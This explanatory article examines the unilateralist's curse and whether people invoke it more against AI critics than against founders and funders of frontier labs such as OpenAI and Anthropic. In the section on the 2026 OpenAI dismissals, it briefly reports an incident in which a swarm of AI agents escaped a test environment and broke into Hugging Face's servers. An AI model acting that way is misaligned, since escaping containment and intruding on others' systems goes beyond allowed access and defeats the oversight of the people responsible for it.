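# Is the unilateralist's curse applied unequally to AI critics and to the builders of frontier labs?

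## What the unilateralist's curse is and how it works

The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a well-meaning group can take an action alone. The action then happens too often, because the person who most overrates it decides for everyone. In debates about AI risk, people cite the curse against those who would publish, protest or issue a warning. Critics of the AI industry complain that founding a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) fits the same description, and that the people who cite the curse seldom apply it to the founders.

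In *Alistair's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, Alistair asked why activists were not using civil disobedience to win a pause in AI development. A commenter cited the unilateralist's curse in reply. Even if most people who considered blockading OpenAI's offices concluded that it would do harm, a small minority who disagreed could still do it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis of the race to build artificial general intelligence, instead applies the term to lab leaders who each rush to be first because each trusts no one else with the technology. Both uses rely on the same short piece of mathematics.

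### The model

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative regardless of what the others think. In its hypothetical example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, changing the climate for everyone. The paper's real cases include a magazine that published how the hydrogen bomb works and a livestock farmer who brought rabbits to Australia.

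The model has N actors and one initiative, whose true value to the common good is V*. The initiative should go ahead only if V* is positive. Each actor's estimate of V* equals V* plus a random error, d, and the actor undertakes the initiative if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and share a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

Suppose that V* is negative. An actor goes wrong when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means when d is greater than −V*. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*), so the chance that this actor rightly holds back is F(−V*). The initiative stays undone only if all N actors hold back. Because their errors are independent, that chance is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is what remains:

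P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Now suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the initiative is worth −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical misjudgement. F(1) is roughly 0.84, so a lone actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With ten actors, at least one does so 82% of the time, even though each is as careful as the lone actor. The table also covers an initiative that is only slightly bad and one that is twice as bad.

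| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts, V* = −0.1 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 95% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 21% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk in the middle column passes 50% at four actors, but the exact figure is 49.9%, so it takes five. For the twenty nations in the aerosol example, the risk would be 97%. The risk approaches certainty as N grows, with one exception. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the same paper, notes that if errors have an upper limit and the initiative's net harm exceeds that limit, nobody ever makes a big enough mistake to go ahead with it.

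How bad the initiative is (the columns) matters as much as how many actors could carry it out (the rows). Hardly anyone would go ahead with a plainly terrible initiative. A little under half of those who could carry out a slightly bad one would do so, which means that in a group of five or ten somebody nearly always goes ahead, but the harm is small. With five actors, the expected loss (the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens) is greatest for an initiative worth about −1. The unit here is the spread of people's errors, so even a catastrophe can be at −1 if informed people disagree wildly about it. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, made this point in a published reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He wrote that "the curse bites harder" for small chances of extreme harm, because there is little data to go on and different actors therefore reach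 very different views.

Letting everyone follow their own judgement is, by contrast, a very reliable way to get good initiatives done. If an initiative's true value is +1 and five people could undertake it, it goes undone only if all five misjudge it, which happens about once in ten thousand times. Any remedy for the curse gives up some of that reliability.

### The same problem in auctions

Economists had already described this pattern as the winner's curse. For example, several companies might bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, without knowing how much oil it holds. Their bids may be right on average, but the field goes to the highest bidder. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020), the most optimistic bidder often overestimates the value and so loses money by winning.

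According to Bostrom and colleagues, the difference is that a bidder wants a bargain for itself, whereas the unilateralist wants what is good for everyone. Another difference is that the overoptimistic bidder bears the loss and may learn from it, while the nation that releases the aerosols spreads the loss over the whole planet.

They also compare the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority vote among people who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as the group grows. Adding people improves the group's average judgement, which helps if they vote, but it also makes the group's most extreme judgement worse, which is dangerous if each may act alone.

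### What the model takes for granted

Everybody in the model acts for the common good. An actor who goes ahead for money or fame may do just as much damage, but that is a different fault and calls for different cures. (This is what makes the curse an awkward thing to accuse someone of. It implies that the person means well.)

The errors are unbiased, so each actor is as likely to rate the initiative too low as too high. People who become too attached to their own projects are more dangerous than the formula implies, since even one such person may act on a very bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues treat this attachment as a separate problem. General pessimism can offset the curse in groups of some sizes, though they suspect such cases are rare.

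The assumption that actors' errors are independent is harder to accept, because people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five launches an initiative worth −1 drops from 58% to about 41%. If all five always make the same error, it drops to 16%, the same as for a single actor. Counting everyone who could act therefore overstates the danger in a fairly close-knit community like AI safety.

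Finally, the model assumes that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. That is reasonable for a secret, which does the same harm whoever reveals it, but much less so for the lab leaders in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each of whom wants to be first because they believe their rivals would handle the technology worse. Something like the curse may still operate among them, since the leader who most overrates their own lab's safety has the strongest reason to hurry. But the formula above does not describe their situation, so anyone who applies the curse to them has to supply a different one.

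The model also applies to steps that can be reversed. The curse is milder when others can undo the step, but they may waste a lot of effort doing so, or have to undo it repeatedly because someone keeps redoing it.

### Blocking alone

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "spoiling" for cases where one member of a group blocks something that requires the cooperation of all. They retell a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays dead. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes simply serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest but mistaken estimate of what the resolution would do.

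They describe spoiling as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed". For example, suppose an initiative worth +1 needs the consent of five people, each of whom consents only if their own estimate is positive. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%, the same figure as in the table. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2012), a technical addendum to the paper, makes the same observation about policies that require unanimity, where the most pessimistic person decides. So the model gives no general reason to prefer inaction, because it counts against a lone objector who can stop an initiative as well as a lone actor who can start one.

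### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that applies to both undertaking and blocking an initiative. It holds that someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to do either alone, to the point where, if everyone did the same, the group would on average do neither too much nor too little. They suggest that people can achieve this by deliberating together, adjusting their own estimates, or keeping their estimates but deferring to others in how they act.

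The natural first step is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve their disagreement. Often it will not. Discussion takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous, so sharing it would be the action in dispute. People can also still disagree when they have the same facts.

An actor can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by reasoning as careful bidders do. A careful bidder assumes that their bid will be the highest, estimates what the object would be worth in that case, and offers that amount, which is less than their first guess. Similarly, the actor can assume that everyone else has considered the initiative and held back, and go ahead if its value is probably still positive.

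Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious actors should be in one simple case. They assumed that the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, that each actor's estimate includes random noise with the same mean and variance, and that all actors use the same threshold. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. An actor whose estimate equals the threshold, and who then learns that all the others held back, should expect the initiative to have a value of 0.

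With four actors, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that somebody launches an initiative worth −1 from 50% to 9%. But it also raises the chance that all four pass up an initiative worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%. These figures also assume that the actors know how many of them there are, share the same starting beliefs and can count on one another to follow the rule. Bostrom and colleagues think real people will rarely manage the calculation.

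*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the 2016 result holds only for naive altruists, who act on their first impression, and not for any group of altruists who can act separately, as people often assume. Suppose that several scientists are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and that each would publish on a favourable impression. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case all the others must have had unfavourable impressions, and a single favourable one should not outweigh them, so a rational scientist keeps quiet. But if everyone reasons like this, the others' silence reveals nothing about their impressions, and the scientist no longer has that reason to keep quiet. The solution is for each scientist to publish on a favourable impression only some of the time.

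The post's worked case assumes that fifteen scientists each have first impressions that are right 75% of the time, and that publishing a harmful paper is exactly as bad as suppressing a good one. Each scientist with a favourable impression should then publish with a probability of about 15%. If the paper is harmful, someone still publishes it about 43% of the time. That is far better than the 99% when everyone follows first impressions, but still poor for fifteen fairly competent people reasoning perfectly. A majority vote would go wrong less than 2% of the time, so private caution is a weak substitute for deciding as a group.

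There is some evidence that people can reason this way. The post cites research on auctions for US federal leases, in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well, and jury experiments in which individuals partly made a similar adjustment. But firms that bid in many auctions get practice and see what their mistakes cost, while someone deciding whether to leak a document or found a company usually gets one try.

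The remaining option is deference in action, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Each actor keeps their own view of the initiative but lets the group decide. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or one procedure will work. They show that even letting the tallest person decide removes most of the loss, since it brings the risk back to that of a single actor. The rules they actually suggest are deferring to existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote among those able to act, or, where no vote is possible, going ahead only if you believe such a vote would favour it. With five actors and an initiative worth −1, a majority vote wrongly approves it about 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They kept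 to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 settled on guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open the harder question of who gets a vote. Two of the three actors able to carry out an initiative may favour it while millions of affected people oppose it. A vote among only those able to act can also be biased in its favour, because some people who thought the initiative a bad idea will for that reason never have acquired the means to carry it out. They also have doubts about the principle as a whole, given how much progress has come from mavericks, and claim only a prima facie case for it.

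Armstrong accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development without worrying about the curse, because the later stages exist to catch such problems. He thinks individual caution is most important where there are no such checks: with small risks of enormous harm, in fields that governments barely regulate, and with new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future artificial intelligence fit all three descriptions.

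## How the argument has been used against critics and against labs

Armstrong's advice to be cautious about AI would apply equally to someone planning a protest and someone founding a lab. In the known examples, however, people have used the curse differently against critics and labs. They have told particular critics to hold back from particular plans. When writing about labs, they have mostly used the curse to explain why AI development is hard to restrain, and have seldom addressed anyone who could act on the warning. Nobody appears to have counted how often people use the curse in either way.

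### The OpenAI picket

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a software engineer from Portland, Oregon, announced on LessWrong that he would fly to San Francisco in about two weeks and organise a week-long picket of OpenAI's headquarters. The model had alarmed him, as had articles by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He wanted press coverage and recruits, and he asked readers for money, a place to stay, help with public relations and comments on the plan.

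Readers voted the post down to −30. Many of their objections concerned poor planning. He had no concrete demand for OpenAI and had done little to rally anyone. One reader pointed out that supporters of a week-long picket with no fixed hour would each turn up at a random time, find nobody there and leave. Another proposed several months of preparation: forming a small working group, settling on one message, working out who could influence OpenAI, and only then choosing a tactic, which might be emailing officials. All of this would be good advice even if he were the only person able to picket OpenAI, so it has nothing to do with the curse.

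Others objected to protest as such because they thought it would cast OpenAI's staff as enemies and make them less open to cooperating on safety. One preferred the quiet work of ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Their claim that the picket would do harm also did not depend on how many people could have organised one. Another reader came closer to the curse by objecting that the first person to volunteer can suddenly direct everyone's spare energy, whether or not that person can follow through.

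A moderator had approved the engineer's first post partly to let him hear some criticism. When he submitted a second post, more concrete but no better prepared, the moderator withheld it and urged him to be wary of unilateralist's curses. The stated reason for withholding it was that new users should not coordinate poor plans on the site, especially if they were not engaging with the feedback. He could still defend his plan in the comments. The decision to withhold the post would have stood without the warning about the curse.

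As an application of the model, the warning was reasonable. Plenty of people could have picketed OpenAI, the engineer plainly meant well, and he had in front of him something like the group verdict that Bostrom and colleagues recommend consulting. (A forum score makes a poor ballot, though. A downvote can mean that the plan is harmful, or that it is half-baked, or that the post is badly written, and one reader wished for a way to disagree without discouraging a well-meaning newcomer.)

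In the same comment, the moderator also criticized OpenAI, calling it "pretty horrific" that some people seem willing to do things that could destroy everything for everyone, and describing the wish to counter them as understandable. This was harsher than the moderator's criticism of the engineer. But the moderator did not apply the unilateralist's curse to the builders. If this was a double standard, much of the reason was that a moderator can hold back a post but not a training run.

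### Blockading OpenAI and blockading oil companies

The commenter who cited the curse to Alistair Stewart on the Effective Altruism Forum began by linking to the picket thread. Stewart's post, *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, listed tactics borrowed mostly from the British climate movement. They ranged from peaceful mass protest and strikes by AI researchers to occupying offices and sabotaging computing hardware. The curse applies to these tactics very unevenly, since one person can carry out sabotage but a strike needs many people to agree.

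Stewart at first thought the warning was about a well-intentioned country pausing AI development alone and leaving it to worse ones. The commenter explained that the worry was about a small group of activists going ahead with a blockade. This might turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the issue, and make the public think of killer robots from films. It might also make research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) look crazy. The commenter therefore thought that anyone considering a blockade should first consult a larger group and listen to its arguments.

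Stewart asked whether the same went for protests against fossil-fuel companies. The commenter thought these were less of a unilateralist situation, partly because experts widely agree that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is bad, but not that AI could drive humanity extinct. In the model, the curse is stronger when people disagree more about the value of the initiative, which here is a protest. People who agree about carbon dioxide can still disagree about whether blocking a road helps. Disagreement about the dangers of AI bears more directly on the decision to build it, so it would be at least as good a reason to warn labs as to warn protesters.

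The commenter also argued that there had already been many climate protests, so one more was unlikely to do serious damage or set the tone for later efforts. This is a fair point about early protests against AI, but it gets weaker with each further protest. The commenter's remaining reason was that clumsy climate policy usually still cuts emissions somewhat, while clumsy AI policy might not reduce the danger at all. Stewart replied that this was an argument for competent policy, when the world had almost no policy. He also said that people could want a moratorium without believing in extinction, since AI could cause other catastrophes.

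The commenter leaned toward thinking direct action against AI was a bad idea but was not sure. That is much milder than using the curse to shut critics up, as people have been accused of doing. Even so, the commenter explained at length why one kind of protest called for special restraint, and neither of them asked whether OpenAI should have consulted a larger group before training its models.

### Public campaigns, letters and warnings

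People have also used the curse to argue against an organisation's campaigning. Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, argued publicly and combatively that the leading labs were endangering everyone. A forum commenter gave two reasons for Conjecture to be more cooperative. The first was that cooperation would make it easier to get through the arrival of powerful AI without unexpected disasters. The second, which the commenter classed as a case of the unilateralist's curse, was that Conjecture's views on the size of the risk and the difficulty of solving it were in the minority, probably even among people who work on AI safety.

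Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, and his colleague Gabe wrote in a joint post that people had told them many times that theirs was a minority voice. They blamed this on dishonesty, saying that many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence, but publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, under which a lab keeps building and adds safeguards as its models become more capable.

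The two of them were hardly neutral, and telling people they are in a minority is different from warning them about the curse. But if they were even partly right, the principle of conformity is hard to apply in practice. It requires people to defer to the group, whose views they must judge largely from what its members are willing to say. If people with alarming views keep quiet because they believe they are outnumbered, their silence helps create the apparent majority. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* found something similar in its case of the risky paper, where silence stopped being evidence once everyone had a strategic reason to stay silent.

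More often, people ask critics for restraint without mentioning the curse. In one LessWrong discussion of OpenAI, a participant argued that public criticism of the company was risky, and ineffective because forum users did not understand its plans or incentives. The risk was that employees might feel their friends in the community were plotting against them. Employees with doubts about the company might then leave, and those who stayed would be less inclined to listen. The participant recommended private, one-to-one conversations instead. They appreciated OpenAI's sincere efforts to improve the world but had no settled view on whether its effect so far was good or bad.

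One participant in a discussion was unsure whether OpenAI was doing good or harm and thanked it for trying, but advised people who wanted to criticise it openly to refrain because they might do harm. This may be the clearest case of unequal caution in the record, even though the word "curse" never appears. Another participant said they had once acted as if a benevolent conspiracy were working out which conversations were safe to have in public. They had come to doubt that this group existed, and deferring to a group makes sense only if it is actually deliberating. They also pointed out that private conversations leave no shared memory for people at different organisations to draw on.

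Clear examples of the curse being used against other kinds of criticism are harder to find. Publishing dangerous information is a textbook case in the theory, but there is no well-known instance of someone citing the curse to stop a researcher from publishing criticism of a lab. The same goes for open letters. Stewart's post quoted the 2023 letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and the commenter who worried about blockades did not object to the letter.

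### Sempere's complaint

In March 2024, the researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere made the suspicion of a double standard explicit. In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, he wrote that the movement's leaders hypocritically used worries about the dangers of maximisation to constrain ordinary members. If he wanted to do something "cool and risky" on his own, he had to beware of the unilateralist's curse and build consensus. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, which gives away the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, had given $30 million to OpenAI. Moskovitz had also funded Anthropic when its president was married to Open Philanthropy's chief executive. Sempere asked whether that was good judgement, or presumably none of his business.

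He estimated that Open Philanthropy directed about 90% of the money in the movement. If so, it could enforce caution on almost everyone else by declining to fund them, and nobody could do the same to it. A norm against acting alone would then restrain people who needed grants far more than those who made them, even if both groups sincerely believed in it.

The evidence for the charge is thin. Sempere presented it as something he felt, and named no occasion on which a leader of the movement had cited the curse against a member. To check his impression, he showed the essay to friends before publishing it, and he distributed it more widely only after several people had told him, some privately, that they shared it. He also corrected the essay. An earlier version attributed the Anthropic funding to Open Philanthropy and hinted that one of the foundation's grantmakers, Luke Muehlhauser, owed his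 seat on Anthropic's board to Moskovitz's investment. Muehlhauser wrote to deny this, and the essay now includes his denial.

When Sempere linked to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called JWS said the charge of hypocrisy did not fit the movement they knew. Arepo replied that the passage was about Open Philanthropy making bold bets of its own that did not seem to respect its professed worries. JWS then explained that they had read it as an accusation of deliberate strategy, which still seemed wrong to them, but allowed that Sempere might have meant only that the messages had that effect. Eric Neyman objected instead that the curse does not apply to someone who is the only person able to take the action.

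The weaker reading is more plausible, and it is enough to support a complaint about double standards. But it offers little evidence about the treatment of AI critics, because Sempere was defending ambitious projects in general and did not mention protests or warnings about AI. He was also accusing a foundation that funded a lab, so his essay doesn't show how anyone judged the lab's founders.

### The curse applied to developers

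The argument has also been used against AI developers, including recently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise the curse while explaining how competition between the United States and China could end with humans losing control of AI. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. They also warn of developers with malevolent intent, to whom the curse does not strictly apply.

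To show how many developers there might be, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the model from the previous section, at least one of 72 independent actors would launch an initiative worth −2 about 81% of the time, compared with 2% for a single actor. The real figure would be much lower, since few of those programmes could have trained a frontier model and their misjudgements were surely correlated. But the example shows that the formula can count as heavily against developers as against protesters.

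*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes closer to identifying someone. It calls the extra value that lab leaders see in beating rivals they distrust the "saviour premium". One of its examples is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who, according to the paper, has argued that his company must be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. The paper uses him to illustrate a motive, which falls short of telling him, before he acts, that he may be the most optimistic person in the group and should defer to the others.

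Forum users have applied the curse to developers too. One used it to challenge Bostrom's proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, arguing that restraint would require everyone to agree because a single optimistic actor could still develop the dangerous technology. This user favoured slowing AI by years or even decades if the world could not coordinate. Another user argued that differences of opinion among labs make competition more dangerous, because the other labs come to treat the least worried lab's level of risk as normal.

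The reply was that the curse matters mainly when a project is bad, that it usually helps good projects go ahead, and that regulators able to veto good projects would create the reverse problem. On this view, the labs' leaders have an ordinary disagreement with their critics over facts and values: they think extinction less likely, or care more about the benefits. The reply is right about the mathematics, but the engineer from Portland could have made the same defence, since he thought more highly of picketing than his readers did. The model starts from ordinary disagreement about whether a step is worth taking, so such disagreement can't by itself show that the curse is absent.

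People apply the curse to labs as well as to critics, but they use it differently. The engineer and Stewart were told that they might be the mistaken optimist and should check with others first, and each could have acted on that. Rendall and colleagues address governments. They want the United States to work on AI safety alone and with others and to avoid provoking a race, and they think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail. These are sensible responses to a problem among states, but none of them involves asking a lab's founder for the personal restraint that the moderator asked of the engineer. The forum comment about the optimistic developer is even less of a call for restraint by any particular builder, and a reader could as easily take it to mean that holding back is pointless.

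### The OpenAI dismissals

A recent case looks at first like the argument being used against insiders. In early October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people after an internal investigation, and that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

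A week later both sides gave their accounts, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It did not specify what they had done, but denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

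Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals. In 2023, a LessWrong reader had recommended METR's quiet work over picketing. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, made public in July 2026, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' joint letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's internal and public statements about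 the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Neither side cited the unilateralist's curse as the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI appealed to its rules and to trust, as an employer might in any industry. The two accounts also differ on whether anyone acted unilaterally. Korbak says he was talking, as part of his work, to an evaluator the company had invited in, while OpenAI says the three went beyond what it had authorised. The case belongs to the wider argument about who may speak to outsiders about what happens inside a lab, and it should not be counted as a use of the curse against a critic.

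### Why the cases cannot show a rate

That list is short, and it comes mostly from two forums with overlapping readerships. It can show that people have used the curse against critics and that others have applied it to developers, but not how often they do either, or whether a critic is more likely than a builder to hear the warning. To find that out, someone would have to collect a sample of protests, letters and disclosures, and another of lab foundings, investments and large training runs, and check in each case whether anyone had raised the curse with the people responsible before they acted.

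Even a large difference in such a count might not reflect bias. The engineer described his plan two weeks ahead and asked strangers to comment, so they did. Companies usually announce a new lab or model after making the decision, when advice to hold back comes too late. They may well have heard the same warning earlier from friends, investors or their own staff, in conversations with no public record.

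## The case that founding and scaling a frontier lab is a unilateral act

Sam Altman and Elon Musk needed nobody's permission to start OpenAI in 2015, and neither did the people who left it to start Anthropic in 2021. Both groups said they were acting for the common good. The consequences would affect everyone, and well-informed people disagreed about whether another lab would make the world safer. Founding a lab therefore fits Bostrom and colleagues' definition of a unilateralist situation at least as well as picketing one does. Armstrong also considered AI one of the fields where individual caution matters most.

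Showing that the curse was at work, and not just that the definition fits, requires evidence that other people could have taken the same step and that the founders went ahead on their own estimate of its value instead of the group's. The evidence is unusually good for OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made years of the founders' emails public.

### Builders in the 2016 paper

Several of Bostrom and colleagues' examples are of people who made or released something, though they also discuss leaks and publications. Thomas Austin, a farmer, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The paper also considers gene drives, which make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. A single laboratory could release an altered mosquito or publish the method.

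The closest precedent for a frontier lab is the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb, might be possible. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. In the paper's account, he unilaterally triggered Britain's bomb project by doing so. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

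Rotblat's unilateral act was a disclosure, though it led to a weapons programme. He knew the bomb was dangerous, but he overestimated the good it would do to have one before somebody else did. A lab founder who sees the dangers of AI just as clearly can make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues, however, think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat's decision was a bad one.

The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, compares the founders of the AI labs with another physicist, Leo Szilard. Szilard kept his idea of a chain reaction quiet for years and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only once he believed Germany was building one. On this view, the labs' founders skipped the period of restraint. It isn't obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training large language models when they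 did. Henryaj admits all of it might have happened anyway.

### The founding of OpenAI

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup funder Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought someone other than Google should develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he sent a plan, and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

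Musk and Altman both took the danger seriously. Musk testified in 2026 that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI and had talked to "anyone and everyone" about its safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). In a 2015 interview that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence. When the interviewer asked whether giving the technology away would empower a Dr Evil, Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman thought that many AIs would keep the occasional bad one in check.

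Few others could have done what OpenAI's founders did. Musk told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman thought he could hire many of the top fifty or so researchers, and Musk proposed announcing a billion dollars of funding. Perhaps a few dozen people could have assembled that much talent and money, which is still more than enough for the curse to be strong.

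OpenAI's founders consulted very little about whether to go ahead. In June 2015, Altman proposed that five people decide how to use the technology for the good of the world: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He also suggested delaying a letter on AI regulation until the project was under way. By November, the proposed board was Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would choose two outsiders by majority vote. They planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email published by OpenAI (2024). The bylaw was a real safeguard, but it left the decision with people who had already decided to build. When OpenAI launched in December, Lashinsky (2015) noted that its founding group included no policymakers or consumer advocates.

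Within a week, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that OpenAI's plan to share its work made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. If AI improved suddenly, sharing might hand a dangerous system to whoever was least careful. In January somebody sent Musk the post and warned him that his approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Within the hour Sutskever answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

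The founders gave a serious answer to a serious objection, but the exchange took place three weeks after OpenAI's launch. It was about whether OpenAI should publish its science, not whether the lab should exist.

People inside OpenAI worried a good deal about one person deciding for everyone. In 2017 Musk wanted a majority stake and full control of a planned for-profit arm. OpenAI says it refused because giving him "unilateral control" would have gone against its mission. According to notes of a conversation, Sutskever and a third co-founder, Greg Brockman, asked whether others could overrule Musk if "literally everyone else disagreed on direction". Altman was still defending the idea in 2026, when he testified in court that no one person should control artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Fortune, 2026).

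The overrule provision is a weak form of the principle of conformity, and Brockman and Sutskever wanted it to bind Musk. Critics of the labs want something similar to bind OpenAI. The company moved slightly in that direction. Brockman's July 2017 outline of its future ended with a government project, dated "??". Its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. But the charter only commits OpenAI to defer to another builder, which doesn't help anyone who thinks nobody should build AGI yet.

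The emails come from a lawsuit in which each side wanted to make the other look bad, and the trial did not settle what the founders had intended. Semafor reported that the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

The $30 million that Sempere complained about was a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy (2017) explained in a public note. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, because it thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI might matter far more than groups that only worked on reducing risk. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research,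 and Open Philanthropy itself proposed the larger grant.

This decision was more careful than the founding. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it listed *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources. Its staff visited OpenAI and talked to other labs, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. But two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, which lets readers discount the advice but doesn't make the advisers' errors independent of OpenAI's.

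The note also explains at length why influence over OpenAI would be valuable, but doesn't discuss whether the money might speed up the technology. Hoffman took up that question shortly afterwards in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI's mere existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and its openness helped developers who cared less about safety. If the research was not relevant, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups working directly on the problem.

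The grant is a weaker example of the curse than the founding. Eric Neyman's objection to Sempere, that the curse needs more than one person able to act, has some force here, since few foundations were both rich enough and worried enough about AI to make such an offer. OpenAI's existence also didn't depend on the grant. OpenAI has said that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was probably about a fifth of the total. The stronger complaint is that a single funder made a large and contested bet after taking advice mainly from people close to it, which can be a mistake even if no one else could have made that bet.

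### Anthropic and later labs

Before he left OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed it to build GPT-3, the language model that showed how much could be achieved through size alone. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics chips, and he wanted to use all of them for a single model. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted by henryaj, reports that many OpenAI researchers doubted it would work, and some argued for scaling up more gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. He needed their support, so the decision was not unilateral within OpenAI. From outside, though, a handful of executives had settled the matter despite their colleagues' doubts.

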